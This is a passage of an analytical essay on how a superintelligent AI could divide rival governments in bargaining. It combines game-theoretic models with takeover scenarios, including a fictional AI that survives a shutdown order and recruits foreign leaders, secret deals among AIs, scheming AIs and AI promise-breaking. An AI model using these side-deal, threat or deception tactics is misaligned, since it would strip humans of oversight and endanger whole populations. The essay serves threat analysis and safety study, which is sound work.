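# How a single superintelligent agent could play divided human parties against each other in bargaining

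## The bargaining situation and its terms

Divide and conquer, in bargaining, means treating parties differently so that each accepts terms they would refuse as a group. Rulers have done this to their subjects, and employers to their workers. A very capable AI system might do the same to governments, companies or political factions by dealing with them separately. The questions are which offers, threats and promises would leave all these humans worse off, under what conditions, and what agreements among them could prevent it.

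Suppose an AI system asks three rival governments, one by one, for permission to run data centres that no human can switch off. One permission gains it little. Two would give it so much computing power that none of the three governments could refuse it anything afterwards, including one that had said no. All three do best if they all refuse. But if a government expects both rivals to refuse, it can agree without doing harm and collect whatever the system is paying. If it expects both to agree, refusing would only forfeit the payment. Its answer matters only if exactly one rival agrees. A fairly small payment may therefore be enough to get each government to sign, and economists who study contracts can solve cases of this kind exactly for each price.

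A superintelligent system is one that far outperforms the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, including negotiation. A mediocre negotiator with enough to offer could also set the trap in the example, but superintelligence would probably make the conditions for it easier to meet. Such a system could judge more accurately than a human envoy how little each government would accept, conduct hundreds of negotiations at once, and offer things that no rival can match, such as new medicines or weapons. Losing would also be more serious, because governments might not get another round in which to recover, as they can against an ordinary counterpart. However, governments may be on their guard against such a capable system, and they may have strong AI advisers of their own.

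### Terms

The *single agent* is the one that deals with all the parties. Here it is a superintelligent AI, while in economic models it is often a seller, a ruler or a defendant. The *parties* are the people or organisations it deals with. Parties that agree to decide or bargain together form a *coalition*. A *side deal* is an agreement between the single agent and one party, outside the parties' joint bargaining.

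A party's *outside option* is what it gets by refusing. For the three governments, this depends on what the others do, since refusing keeps a government safe only if another refuses too. The dependence comes from an *externality*, an effect of one party's deal on parties outside that deal. Externalities can also help those parties. In one example from *Sequencing bilateral negotiations with externalities*, a big country negotiates trade agreements with several smaller ones. Each agreement hurts the other small countries if the small countries' exports are substitutes for each other, and helps them if the exports are complements.

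A party is *pivotal* when its choice decides the outcome, given the choices of the others. Once two of the three governments have signed, the third is no longer pivotal, so its refusal protects nobody. A *discriminatory offer* gives one party better or worse terms than another in the same position. For example, the AI might pay one government well and another hardly anything for the same permission. *Commitment* is the ability to bind oneself to a promise or threat so that others believe it. An AI that cannot commit will have trouble bargaining with promises about how it will behave once it no longer needs anyone's permission.

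This list omits the word "principal" because AI researchers and economists could use it for opposite sides of the bargain. In writing about AI, a principal is usually a human or organisation whose instructions the system follows. In contract economics, the principal is the side that makes the offers, such as the big country in the trade example, and the "agents" are those who receive them. An economist would therefore call the AI in the opening case the principal, while an AI researcher might use the word for the governments.

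### The stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists have two standard models of why parties who would gain by acting together may fail to do so. One, the stag hunt, comes from a passage in Rousseau. Each of two hunters chooses between hunting a stag, which takes both of them to catch, and catching a hare alone. *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms 2001) sets the payoffs at 3 for a hare, 4 for a share of the stag and 0 for hunting the stag alone. The table shows what a hunter gets from each choice.

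| | The other hunts stag | The other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 4 | 0 |
| **Hunt hare** | 3 | 3 |

If both hunt stag or both hunt hare, neither gains by switching alone. Game theorists call such a stable pair of choices a Nash equilibrium. This game has two, and hunting stag is the better one for everybody, but doubt about the other hunter can prevent it. A hunter who thinks the other will go for the stag with probability *p* expects 4*p* from joining and 3 from the hare, and so has to be more than 75% sure. The difficulty grows with the number of hunters. If ten must all take part, and a hunter treats the others' choices as independent, that hunter needs to be about 97% sure of each of the other nine. Skyrms cites David Hume's example of the same difficulty, in which two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow but a thousand cannot. For governments facing an AI, refusing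 its offer corresponds to hunting stag, and taking it to hunting hare.

In the story behind the prisoner's dilemma, a single agent tempts two parties to act against their shared interest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) describes a prosecutor who holds two robbers in separate cells and offers to free either one if he confesses while his partner stays silent. Each does better by confessing whatever the other does, yet if both confess, both end up worse off than if they had stayed silent. Here, cooperating means staying silent and defecting means confessing. Skyrms gives each player the following payoffs.

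| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 1 |
| **Defect** | 4 | 2 |

Repeating the game changes this. Suppose that after every round there is a 60% chance of another, so that a game lasts 2.5 rounds on average. The players have only two strategies: always defect, or "Trigger", which means cooperating until the other player defects and then always defecting. Two Trigger players each earn 3 a round, or 7.5 in all on average. Someone who always defects against a Trigger player earns 4 in the first round and then 2 a round for an average of 1.5 more rounds, or 7 in all.

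| | The other plays Trigger | The other always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | 7.5 | 4 |
| **Always defect** | 7 | 5 |

The game is again a stag hunt, in which cooperation can sustain itself if each player is more than two-thirds sure that the other will cooperate. If the chance of another round falls below 50%, it becomes a prisoner's dilemma again. This threshold matters a good deal in the AI case because rival governments cooperate, when they do, largely in the expectation of meeting again. An offer that promises one of them a decisive and permanent lead makes further rounds less likely.

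The single agent is not a player in these games but can change the payoffs in their tables. In *Divide and Conquer*, Posner, Spier and Vermeule (2009) classify such tactics in law and politics. They add to both games a third party who does not play but loses if the players cooperate. This third party can sabotage communication, pay bribes or impose penalties. In the stag hunt, even small bribes or penalties make cooperation harder. If the value of a hare rises by 0.5, a hunter has to be 87.5% sure that the other will hunt stag, instead of 75%. A fine of 0.5 on anyone who hunts stag has the same effect. Stopping the hunters from communicating weakens their trust in each other without changing any payoffs.

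Moving in sequence can help the parties cooperate. If one hunter sets out first and the other watches, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, rational players should have no difficulty, because the second does best to follow the first to the stag and the first knows this. Governments might likewise find it easier to cooperate if an AI approached them one at a time, in the open. *First They Came for the Others* (Che, Huang and Lim, 2026) shows how this can still fail. In its model, an attacker moves against one victim, and a bystander sees whether the victim fights before deciding whether to help. If the bystander knows that it is the next target, it helps, and the victim, expecting this, fights. With full information, then, the attacker cannot take both in turn without resistance. It can divide them only if the bystander thinks the attack may concern only the other two.

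Suppose a victim loses 10 if conquered and 2 by fighting, and the attacker wins 30% of the time against two defenders and 90% of the time against one. Each defender then loses 5 on average in a joint fight, 10 by surrendering and 11 by fighting alone. The bystander stays out if it puts the chance of being attacked next at 50% or less. That chance depends on how much the attacker loses by attacking. In a simple version of the model, the attacker's gains from the two victims are independent draws spread evenly between 0 and 1, and everyone knows which victim is worth more. If the attacker loses *c* by attacking, and it attacks the more valuable victim, the chance that the other is also worth attacking is (1 − *c*)/(1 + *c*). When *c* is 0.2, the chance is 67% and the bystander joins the fight. When *c* is 0.5, it is 33%, and either division or joint resistance is possible. A shocking move that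 brings the attacker heavy losses looks like an exception, so the bystander learns less from it about its own danger. Che and colleagues have wars and purges in mind, but the inference would be much the same for a government that hears of an AI's strange and very specific request to its neighbour.

### Using a quarrel and making one

The single agent may not have to start the rivalry. In 1908, the German sociologist Georg Simmel described a third party who profits from an existing quarrel (*The Sociology of Georg Simmel*, a collection in English translation). He called this figure the *tertius gaudens*, "the third who enjoys". He used *divide et impera*, "divide and rule", for a third party who "intentionally produces the conflict" in order to dominate.

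A third party that merely profits from a quarrel between two others can be quite weak. When the two sides are nearly equal, a small addition to either one decides the outcome, which is why, in Simmel's example, minor parliamentary parties can set severe conditions for their support. By the same reasoning, an AI would need only enough strength to tip the balance between two governments, not more strength than either of them. The two sides also don't have to be enemies. When a peasant's holding is split between two peasants, the lord can try to demand from each a little more than half of the duty the first one owed. The authorities in Bohemia had to forbid this by decree in 1751.

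Creating a quarrel takes more work, and Simmel orders the methods by degree. A ruler may forbid associations before anyone has thought of forming one. The Incas, he reports, split a conquered tribe in half and gave the two overseers slightly different ranks, close enough for the lower one to resent the higher. In the most extreme method, the third party secretly stirs up open fighting. Unequal gifts are a common tool, but they failed among Aboriginal groups in Australia, who shared every gift regardless of who had received it.

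The distinction affects what anyone could detect. Sowing distrust requires an action, such as spreading a false report, that may leave traces. But if governments already distrust each other, an AI that takes their best offer may do nothing an inspector would call misconduct, and the governments could still lose everything at risk in the opening example.

In both cases the advantage ends when the two others act as a unit, even if they are not reconciled. Simmel describes English trades that fought over which of them should do a given job, while the employer pushed wages down by threatening to give the work to the other trade. The proposed remedy was to fix a standard wage for every job in advance and leave open which trade would do it. The employer would then be unable to profit from the trades' rivalry, even if they went on disliking each other.

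### Exploitation and ordinary trade

Separate deals, different prices and hard bargaining are part of normal commerce, most of which benefits the parties. In another story from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bill has a blue cap and wants a red one, Rose has a red cap and wants a blue one, and both gain by swapping. An AI that sold three governments a cure for a disease at three different prices could leave all of them far better off. A useful test for exploitation is to compare what the parties end up with to what they would have had if all had refused. If they are worse off, the single agent has exploited their division. If they are better off but get less than they could have won by bargaining jointly, they have made a poor bargain, which is less serious than being exploited.

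Two offers in the stag hunt show how close these can be. In the first, the single agent pays 1.5 to anyone who hunts hare. This is trade, since both hunters end up with 4.5, more than the 4 they would get from hunting stag together, and the agent pays 3 in total for what it wanted. In the second, the agent promises the 1.5 only to a hunter who hunts hare while the other hunts stag. Hunting hare then brings 4.5 if the other hunts stag and 3 if the other hunts hare, while hunting stag brings 4 and 0. Hare is better either way, so the stag hunt has become a prisoner's dilemma. Both hunt hare and get 3 instead of 4, and the agent pays nothing because neither hunter meets the condition. The agent makes both hunters the same promise, which discriminates only in whom it would reward. The trick depends on commitment, because hunters who doubt that the agent would pay are back in the original game.

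*Exploiting Plaintiffs Through Settlement* (Che and Spier, 2008) models one defendant facing many plaintiffs when going to trial has fixed costs. The defendant makes each plaintiff a separate offer, and the plaintiffs settle for less than their claims are jointly worth. They lose more when there are more plaintiffs and when the offers come one after another. The plaintiffs can increase their combined settlement by paying one another, which resembles the Australian practice of sharing gifts.

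The same model also has a benefit, since more cases settle and less money is spent on litigation. Posner and colleagues likewise hold that dividing people can raise social welfare as well as lower it. A prosecutor who separates two robbers serves the public, and so does a buyer who breaks up a cartel. Division raises welfare in these examples because people outside the divided group gain. If the parties are governments that together represent most of humanity, few outsiders would be left to benefit.

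### Kinds of evidence

No one has observed a superintelligent agent bargaining, so all the evidence is indirect. Scenario arguments about what such an agent would do, such as the one by the researcher Carl Shulman, are only as good as their premises. Formal models like those above can prove that division works under stated payoffs, but other evidence is needed to show whether real governments have such payoffs. Experimenters have had people play some of these games for money, usually for small sums. Tests of current AI models measure how well they negotiate and persuade, but it is unclear how far the results carry over to a much stronger system. The historical record has the highest stakes and involves real rulers, companies and states, but the side doing the dividing was always human.

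## Arguments that a superintelligent agent would divide humans

In a 2023 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, the researcher Carl Shulman described how an AI might gain power by making separate offers to rival governments. The AI he imagines has aims that conflict with human aims, but it still needs things that only humans can give it, such as land, workers and a government's backing.

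Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, gives the usual reason an AI would want power, which is that more power, autonomy and resources will help it achieve whatever goal it has. He traces this argument to Steve Omohundro's work of 2008 and Nick Bostrom's of 2014. Goldstein also argues that a system dramatically stronger than humanity would have no more need to negotiate with humans than a person has to negotiate with ants. Divide and conquer is therefore a danger mainly while the AI has a lot to offer but could still lose if governments acted together. Even a superintelligent system could be in that position if it had few factories or robots of its own.

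### Shulman's argument

The argument starts from distrust among the great powers. None of them wants an AI to overthrow it, but Shulman thinks they may still fail to convince one another that they won't race ahead. This premise looks reasonable today. Niall Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, describes two barely controlled AI races, one between companies and one between superpowers, and sees little sign of an arms control agreement between the United States and China.

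In such a world, a country without the newest AI might be helpless against one that has it, so governments that lag behind would give up a great deal to catch up. An AI acting on its own account could take advantage of this. If the United States and its allies were in the lead, it might offer North Korea, China or Russia technology in return for sites and workers to build robots or data centres under its control. These governments would have good reason to doubt the AI, so it would immediately give them something whose benefits they could check. It could then point out that refusing would not keep them safe, since the leading powers would carry on developing AI and some other government or organisation might take the deal.

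An AI can win a government's consent with a much smaller offer if the government fears that someone else will accept. Suppose one acceptance is enough to give the AI control. (This is the extreme case of Shulman's point that an AI able to strengthen its allies needs fewer of them.) A government gains *b* from the deal, loses *L* if the AI gets control, and puts the chance that someone else will accept at *q*. Accepting is worth *b* − *L* and refusing is worth −*qL*, so the government accepts if *b* is more than (1 − *q*)*L*. If it is sure that all the others will refuse, only an offer worth more than its whole loss would tempt it. But if there are fifty other governments, and it gives each a 5% chance of accepting independently of the rest, *q* is about 92% and an offer worth 8% of the loss is enough. Because *q* is the government's own estimate, the AI only has to make acceptance elsewhere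 look likely for a smaller offer to work.

Shulman's AI could also threaten to harm every country and exempt those that give in, or it could threaten a leader personally, so that the leader's interest differs from the country's. The AI gives up very little by granting an exemption, which works like the fine on hunting stag because it penalizes holding out. Shulman thinks human factions could end up doing much of the work of subjugating humanity, and he cites the conquest of Mexico as a precedent.

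### An offer to several dozen governments

*AI 2027*, a scenario from 2025, imagines a leading American company racing against China and domestic competitors. A follow-up, the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), includes an offer very close to the one Shulman described. The American president orders the shutdown of an AI called Agent-4 after tests suggest it is secretly working against its makers. Copies survive, and Agent-4 writes to political leaders in several dozen countries.

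Agent-4 concedes that other countries' leaders have reason to distrust it, but argues that they should trust the United States even less, because within a year American AI will be strong enough to dominate everyone. It says that its help would let them keep up, and that they could watch everything it did and switch it off whenever they liked. It adds that they are free to decline and fall behind the countries that accept. To leaders who might be receptive, it mentions that its abilities would also be useful for personal and political gain.

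The United States replies with a threat and a rival offer. Any government that hosts Agent-4 will face trade restrictions and the expulsion of its diplomats. Governments that open their large data centres to inspection will share 15% of America's AI computing power and get access to a more trustworthy model, and the closest allies will also get votes on some major decisions. The closest allies and a number of other countries accept. More than a dozen governments, including India, Brazil and Russia, refuse because they would still depend on the United States, and they begin using Agent-4 for minor tasks. The American offer also has a credibility problem, since it doesn't guarantee access to later, better models. Agent-4's hosts do badly in the end. It agrees with two other AIs on how to divide outer space without telling its hosts.

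The story shows in some detail how Shulman's steps could fit together. But its author decided how each government would respond, so it is weak evidence of how likely these events are. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, says the events feel "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic", but that similar things happen quite often in the group's tabletop exercises, a kind of war game. Those exercises are slightly better evidence because the players choose their own moves, though the players don't face the stakes that real governments would.

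### What a superintelligent agent could do better than a human

One reason a superintelligent agent could divide people more cheaply than a human ruler is that it would have better information. Suppose an AI needs the consent of two out of three governments, and the lowest payments they would accept are 2, 5 and 9. If it doesn't know which government would accept which amount, it has to offer 5 to all of them, and it pays a total of 10 to the two that accept. If it does know, it can pay 2 to one and 5 to another, for a total of 7. Shulman expects such an AI to negotiate better than the best humans and to have far more data about its counterparts, and probably a lot of secret information.

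If many copies of the AI negotiated at the same time, the governments would have little time to consult one another before answering, while the copies could pool everything they learned. The copies might tell each government a different story. Patel gives the human example of Lyndon Johnson, who for decades persuaded conservative southerners that he was their ally and then, as president, did the opposite of what they expected. Governments could protect themselves by showing each other the messages they receive, but a government tempted by its offer has a reason to keep it private.

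Shulman is more cautious about persuasion. He says that people resist it a good deal and that none of these tools is a "magic weapon", though together they might decide the outcome.

The AI's biggest advantage may be the technology it can offer. A human ruler usually offers money, land or offices, which a rival can often match. The AI's technology would be harder to match, but only as long as no one else has a comparable AI. The AI Futures Project observed at the start of 2026 that several companies were close to the lead, and in the project's scenario, Washington can make a rival offer because it has a strong AI of its own.

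An AI's patience is harder to judge. An AI faces no elections and doesn't grow old, and a bargainer who can wait usually gets better terms. But an AI that expects a stronger rival soon has to hurry. In the 2026 scenario, Agent-4 and its Chinese ally put their chance of taking over at only 10% and expect to fall behind, so they settle. They still get more than their strength would justify, because the other side is more afraid of a destructive conflict than they are. Shulman also argues that an AI's threats should be taken seriously because it may not care whether particular copies of it survive.

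### Whether any government would accept

In the interview, Patel asked what government would be stupid enough to help an AI build robot armies. Shulman agreed that one might hope none would, but he thought the AI would have plenty of arguments. It could say that it never elected the officials who control it, that it has nothing against keeping humanity alive, and that treating a partner well afterwards would require little of it. A government could not rule any of this out and would know that others were hearing the same arguments.

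The offer would probably look more harmless than an invitation to build a robot army. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, governments begin by giving Agent-4 low-stakes tasks. Some later let it into their police work and weapons systems, when crime and the threat of war have made them desperate, and each step looks fairly sensible given the one before. The objection also works only if nearly every government refuses. In the calculation above, each of the fifty governments has a 95% chance of refusing, yet there is a 92% chance that at least one accepts. The objection is stronger if the AI needs several major powers to accept. It may need them, because a small, isolated state may have too little to give and other states can punish it.

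### Whether an AI's promises are believable

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think humans should not make such deals at all. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine a young AI that humans could still shut down offering humanity a share of the universe's resources in return for being allowed to become superintelligent. They expect it to break its word, because they think human honour is a quirk of our evolution that AI training is unlikely to reproduce, and because nobody could punish a superintelligence for cheating. They allow that weaker AIs may keep their promises, but the stronger version may feel no more bound by them than an adult does by a promise made at the age of four.

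Even an AI that could bind itself would have trouble convincing humans, because they can't distinguish it from a liar. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to buying a used car for $8,000 that is worth $10,000 if it works and nothing if it doesn't. The buyer has to be more than 80% sure that it works. If dishonest sellers can recognise the buyers who know nothing about engines, those buyers will get the broken cars. Tools supplied by the AI for checking its honesty would not help, since humans could not be sure of the tools either.

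If this is right, dividing people becomes harder. An AI that nobody believes cannot use a bare promise like the one that trapped the stag hunters. It has to hand over technology first, as Shulman suggests, and risk that the government gives nothing back. The two could trade in small instalments, but that takes longer and gives other governments time to notice. Promises would still work on any government that wrongly believed them. They might also work on a government that distrusts the AI but distrusts a human rival more. Agent-4, for example, asks foreign leaders only to distrust it less than they distrust Washington.

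Goldstein uses a standard model of war. Two sides contest a pot of resources worth 1. War destroys a share *d* of it, and side A wins what remains with probability *p*. Fighting is therefore worth *p*(1 − *d*) to A and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) to B. If *p* is 50% and *d* is 20%, each side expects 0.4 from war, so both prefer any peaceful split that gives each more than 0.4. But if both sides believe they have a 70% chance of winning, each wants at least 0.56, and no split gives both that much. Goldstein thinks AIs and humans could easily disagree in this way, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and there have been no earlier wars of this kind to learn from.

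The AI's growing strength also creates a commitment problem. Suppose humans would win a war with 70% probability this year but only 10% next year, war again destroys 20% of the pot, and whoever wins this year keeps what is left in both years. Fighting now is worth 0.56 a year to humans, or 1.12 in total. If they keep the peace, the AI can limit them to 0.08 next year, because that is all they could then expect from fighting. Even if the AI gave them the entire pot this year, they would get only 1.08 over the two years, less than from fighting now. A promise of a larger share next year would solve this, but by then the AI would have no reason to keep it. Some bargains also shift power themselves. Goldstein's examples are bargains over an AI's right to improve itself and over a human's ability to switch it off. The opening example's permission for data centres that no human can switch off is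 another.

Goldstein treats humanity as one side, but an AI that divided humanity could secure peace with much smaller concessions. If three governments together would have a 70% chance of winning, they can hold out for a share of 0.56. If each would have only a 10% chance on its own, each will settle for anything over 0.08, or 0.24 in total. The coming shift in power gives a united humanity a reason to act early, so the AI has a reason to keep governments apart until the shift has happened. It could do this with fairly small concessions and promises that need to be believable for only a year or two.

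### Several AIs

Humans might instead be able to divide AIs against each other. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, shared and annotated an essay by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Buterin argues that *AI 2027* underrates how far people's defences would improve along with the leading AI, partly with the help of other AIs. In the discussion, a commenter called GideonF suggested that an AI with two AI rivals might do better by siding with humans. It could help humans defeat the other two in exchange for, say, 80% of all future resources, instead of splitting everything three ways with its rivals. If both plans were equally likely to succeed, the AI would prefer the human offer as long as it thought there was at least a 42% chance that humans would honour it.

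Tom Davidson, another participant, thought humans had an advantage as partners. Humans have legal institutions that they are committed to upholding, while AIs planning to break the law and lie have little reason to trust one another. Any of these AIs could also inform on the others.

Thane Ruthenis replied that humans could neither verify nor enforce a deal with a superintelligence, and that it would betray them once they were no longer useful. Lukas Finnveden doubted that humans would offer so much, even to save themselves, or could judge the AIs' accusations against each other. Davidson granted that superintelligent AIs would eventually be better than humans at pursuing useful deals, but pointed out that a few people might be enough to make a credible offer, and that some AIs might be content with a modest one.

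Much depends on whether the AIs could trust each other. Yudkowsky and Soares think superintelligences could, by examining each other's minds. Their institute wrote simple programs that can read each other's code, including one called FairBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Any two FairBots cooperate, even if their code is different. Humans cannot read an AI like this, so they could not join such an agreement. *AI 2027 Response* is more sceptical of agreements between AIs. A lead of a few months could make one AI far more intelligent than the other, and it is unclear how they would enforce a contract. The AIs in the 2026 scenario enforce theirs by depending on each other at first, and later by building a new AI to carry it out.

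Competition between AIs may not help most governments even if it lasts. Kokotajlo imagines *AI 2027* ending with power concentrated in two centres, one American and one Chinese, which could make a deal with each other that excludes the rest of the world. To prevent this, the other governments would need something to offer one of the centres, and they would have to agree on it. Governments that cannot agree to refuse a single AI may find this just as hard.

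### Deals that could help humans

Some researchers want humans to make more deals with AIs. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) is about AIs that secretly work against their developers but have less than about a 1% chance of ever gaining significant control. Such an AI would expect to be replaced by stronger successors, possibly with quite different goals. Developers could offer to pay into a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. In return, the AI would reveal that it is misaligned, stop sabotaging safety research and help make later systems safe. Most of the money would stay in escrow until humans could judge whether the AI had kept the deal.

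Humans could also use divide and conquer against AIs. An early AI can side either with humans or with a later AI, and humans have an advantage because they already exist and can negotiate with it openly. According to Redwood Research, the main difficulty is getting the AI to believe them. Alexa Pan, who works there, makes the same point in Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*. Developers have a strong incentive to trick AIs into confessing, so the AIs will be wary. Finnveden and two colleagues have proposed that companies attach an "honest" tag to genuine offers. Paying an AI for evidence of its past scheming could also backfire, because it gives the AI a reason to scheme more and save the evidence.

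At least one small trial has used real money. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish, who is responsible for model welfare at the AI company Anthropic, gave Anthropic's model Claude 3 Opus a way to object to tasks instead of deceiving them. In one version, an objection came with a donation of up to $4,000 to causes the model chose. The model took the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers donated the $4,000. However, the money had no more effect than letting the model take its objection to Fish. Offers can evidently change what a current model does, but there is less reason to think that payment does.

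A ban on all bargaining with AIs would give up whatever could be achieved by deals such as offering an AI a donation held in escrow. These deals differ from the ones Shulman describes mainly in how much risk they impose on outsiders. A government that lets an AI build data centres that only the AI controls endangers other countries as well as its own, whereas a donation held in escrow puts hardly anyone at risk. But a company that paid its AI in computing power or influence would be making a side deal much like the government's, and the people put at risk would have no say in it.

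## Models of buying consent one party at a time

Shulman's AI would deal with governments separately, and economists have models of how much it would have to offer them. Adding a few numbers to the opening example of the three governments and the data centres turns it into such a model.

### Three governments in turn

The agent visits governments A, B and C once each, in that order, and offers each a payment for its permission. Each government gives a final yes or no, and everyone sees the offers and answers. If at least two consent, the agent gains *V* and each government loses 10, including one that refused. Otherwise, the agent gains nothing and the governments lose nothing.

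The model is solved backward from the last visit, which is to C. If exactly one of A and B has signed, C decides the outcome. C will want just over 10, which the agent will pay only if *V* is more than 10. At the earlier visit to B, if A has signed and *V* is more than 10, B knows that if it refuses, the agent will buy C's consent instead. B loses 10 either way, so it signs for a token payment. If A has refused, the agent needs both B and C, and each will want 10, so the agent will pay them only if *V* is more than 20.

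A can work all this out before it answers. If *V* is 8, the agent cannot afford even one government at the full price, and it fails. If *V* is 12, A can stop the agent by refusing, because the agent would not then spend 20 on B and C. A therefore gets just over 10, and B signs for a token payment. If *V* is 25, A's refusal would not stop the agent, which would go on to buy B and C, so A and B each sign for a token payment.

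| *V* | A receives | B receives | Governments' net loss | Agent's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **8** | nothing | nothing | 0 | 0 |
| **12** | just over 10 | a token | about 20 | about 2 |
| **25** | a token | a token | about 30 | about 25 |

The agent pays the least when it has the most to gain. When *V* is 25, it must be able and willing to spend the 20 that A expects it to spend on B and C, but it never has to spend it. Nobody needs to trust its promises, because it pays on the spot and it would be in its own interest to pay the others. Yet the governments lose 30 so that the agent can gain 25. If they could answer jointly, they would want at least 30, which the agent would have no reason to pay.

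The result at 25 depends on A being sure the other two would sell. Suppose A thinks there is a 20% chance that one of them would refuse at any price. Refusing would then give A a 20% chance of saving 10, so A would want at least 2 to sign. A government known for being hard to buy therefore raises the amount the agent must pay the others.

### Naked exclusion

This kind of model comes from a dispute about monopoly. Economists of the Chicago school argued that a monopolist could not profit by paying customers to promise never to buy from a rival, because a monopoly costs the customers more than it earns the seller. Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (1991), in *Naked Exclusion*, showed that the monopolist might not have to compensate customers for that loss. They called exclusion "naked" when its only purpose is to keep rivals out.

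Their argument works only if the rival needs a minimum number of customers. If there are 100 customers and the rival needs 15, the seller has to sign up only 86 to keep the rival out. A customer who expects the others to sign loses nothing by signing too, because the rival will stay away anyway. If all the customers expect the others to refuse, they refuse as well. Both outcomes are stable, as in the stag hunt, and the customers prefer the one in which nobody signs.

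When the seller visits customers one after another, it may not need them to be pessimistic. In another example from Rasmusen and colleagues, the seller needs signatures from 90 of 100 customers. The monopoly earns the seller 10 per customer and costs each customer 14. Buying 90 signatures at 14 each would cost 1,260, but the monopoly is worth only 1,000 to the seller.

Suppose the seller nevertheless buys the first 70 signatures for 980. It can't recover that money, but the remaining 30 customers are worth 300 to it, so it would pay the full price of 280 for the 20 more signatures it needs. The next 10 customers can see that refusing would only make the seller pay the last 20, so they sign for nothing, and then so do the last 20. The first 70 can see this too, and none of them can stop the seller by refusing alone, so they also sign for nothing. The seller gets its monopoly free, even though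 it could not have afforded to pay full price for the signatures.

This is possible because there are customers it doesn't need. The same thing happens if a fourth government joins the example in which *V* is 12. If the first of the four refuses, the agent still wins against the other three, so the first signs for a token payment. The agent then needs only one more permission and has three governments to ask, so it gets that for a token payment too. Adding the fourth government reduces the agent's total payment from just over 10 to almost nothing.

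In 2000, Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston corrected parts of this theory and analysed a version in which the seller fully compensates just enough customers to keep the rival out, and the rest follow. Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (2000) replied, accepting the corrections but stressing that exclusion is normally too expensive and is profitable only under limited conditions. For example, if the rival could survive on a single customer, each customer could bring it in by refusing to sign, so each would want the full 14 to sign. The equivalent for governments would be a country that could keep itself safe from the AI whatever its neighbours did.

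### Outside options and threats

Segal (1999), in *Contracting with Externalities*, found a formula that covers naked exclusion along with corporate takeovers, debt restructuring and several other cases. The single agent offers each party just enough to make it indifferent between signing and refusing while all the others sign. The agent's profit is therefore the total surplus, meaning everyone's gains minus everyone's losses, less the sum of the parties' outside options:

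*f*(*x*) + Σ *u*ᵢ(*x*) − Σ *u*ᵢ(0, *x*₋ᵢ)

Here *x* lists what each party trades with the agent, *f* is the agent's gain before payments, and *u*ᵢ is party *i*'s gain. In the last term, party *i* trades nothing while the others trade as planned.

If the three governments all answer at the same time, with *V* at 25, the total surplus is 25 − 30, or −5. If only A and B sign, either could have stopped the agent by refusing, so their outside options are 0, and C's is −10. The agent's profit is −5 + 10, or 5. If all three sign, each would lose 10 even if it refused, so the outside options add up to −30 and the profit is 25. The third permission adds nothing to the agent's computing power, but it raises the profit by 20 because no government can then stop the agent by refusing alone.

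The agent gains by making refusal worse for the parties, even if the total surplus shrinks, so its interest can differ from everyone's joint interest. Segal shows that if a party's outside option does not depend on the other deals, the agent chooses whatever maximises the total surplus. The agent tends to make too many deals if they harm those who refuse, and too few if they help those who refuse.

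The formula assumes that when several outcomes are stable, the parties end up in the one the agent likes best. Segal's later paper, *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities* (2003), examines what happens if the agent cannot steer them there or has to offer everyone the same contracts. Either restriction reduces trade if parties become keener to sign as more of the others sign, and has little or no effect if they become less keen. Both restrictions typically reduce the inefficiency.

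So far, each party's deal has depended only on its own answer. An agent that can make each deal depend on the other parties' answers too is much more dangerous. Segal shows that such an agent will choose the outcome with the largest total surplus and threaten anyone who refuses with the harshest punishment available. In the example, the surplus is largest if nobody gives permission. The agent could propose that each government pay it 10 and promise to give permission if another government refuses to pay. A government that refused while the others accepted would lose 10, the same as if it had paid, so it might as well pay. The governments lose 30 in total, and the agent collects that 30, which is more than the data centres are worth to it, and builds nothing. An economist would still call this outcome efficient because it wastes nothing.

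Threats of this kind work badly on large groups. Suppose any missing answer triggers the punishment and each answer has a 1% chance of getting lost. With three governments, the other two answers both arrive 98% of the time, so a government can be fairly sure that its own answer matters. With 200 parties, the chance that all the other answers arrive is 14%, and with 1,000 it is about one in 23,000. Segal proves that as numbers grow, small parties eventually act as if their own answers made no difference, provided the expected number of lost answers also keeps growing. This form of blackmail then stops working, but the agent can still make ordinary offers, and it can offer less when nobody thinks refusing will help.

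### Whom to pay most

An agent that cannot rely on the parties to expect the worst must pay at least one of them enough to sign no matter what the others do. For this reason, the employer in a 2004 model by the economist Eyal Winter pays identical workers unequally. *Rank Uncertainty in Organizations* (Halac, Lipnowski and Rappoport, 2020) contrasts that model with its own.

Suppose effort costs each of two workers 6, and their employer pays bonuses only if their project succeeds. It succeeds 10% of the time if neither makes an effort, 30% if one does and 90% if both do. If each worker expects the other to make an effort, a bonus of 10 is enough, because a worker's own effort raises the chance of success by 60 percentage points, which is worth 6. If each expects the other to be idle, effort adds only 20 points, worth 2, and both stay idle. To prevent this, the employer can promise one worker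 slightly more than 30, which makes effort worthwhile whatever the other does. The other worker knows this and will work for slightly more than 10.

The difference in pay has nothing to do with merit or need. An AI could likewise offer two similar countries very different terms without favouring either. The generous offer would mainly make the other country's refusal pointless.

When the parties differ, the agent has to decide whom to pay in full. *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts* (Chan 2025) solves this for a large class of models. If the parties' decisions all affect one shared good or harm, the agent should start with the party that cares least about it. Suppose two governments can each let an AI into their power grids. The first permission harms each country by 3 units, and the second by 1 more. Government B minds each unit twice as much as government A does.

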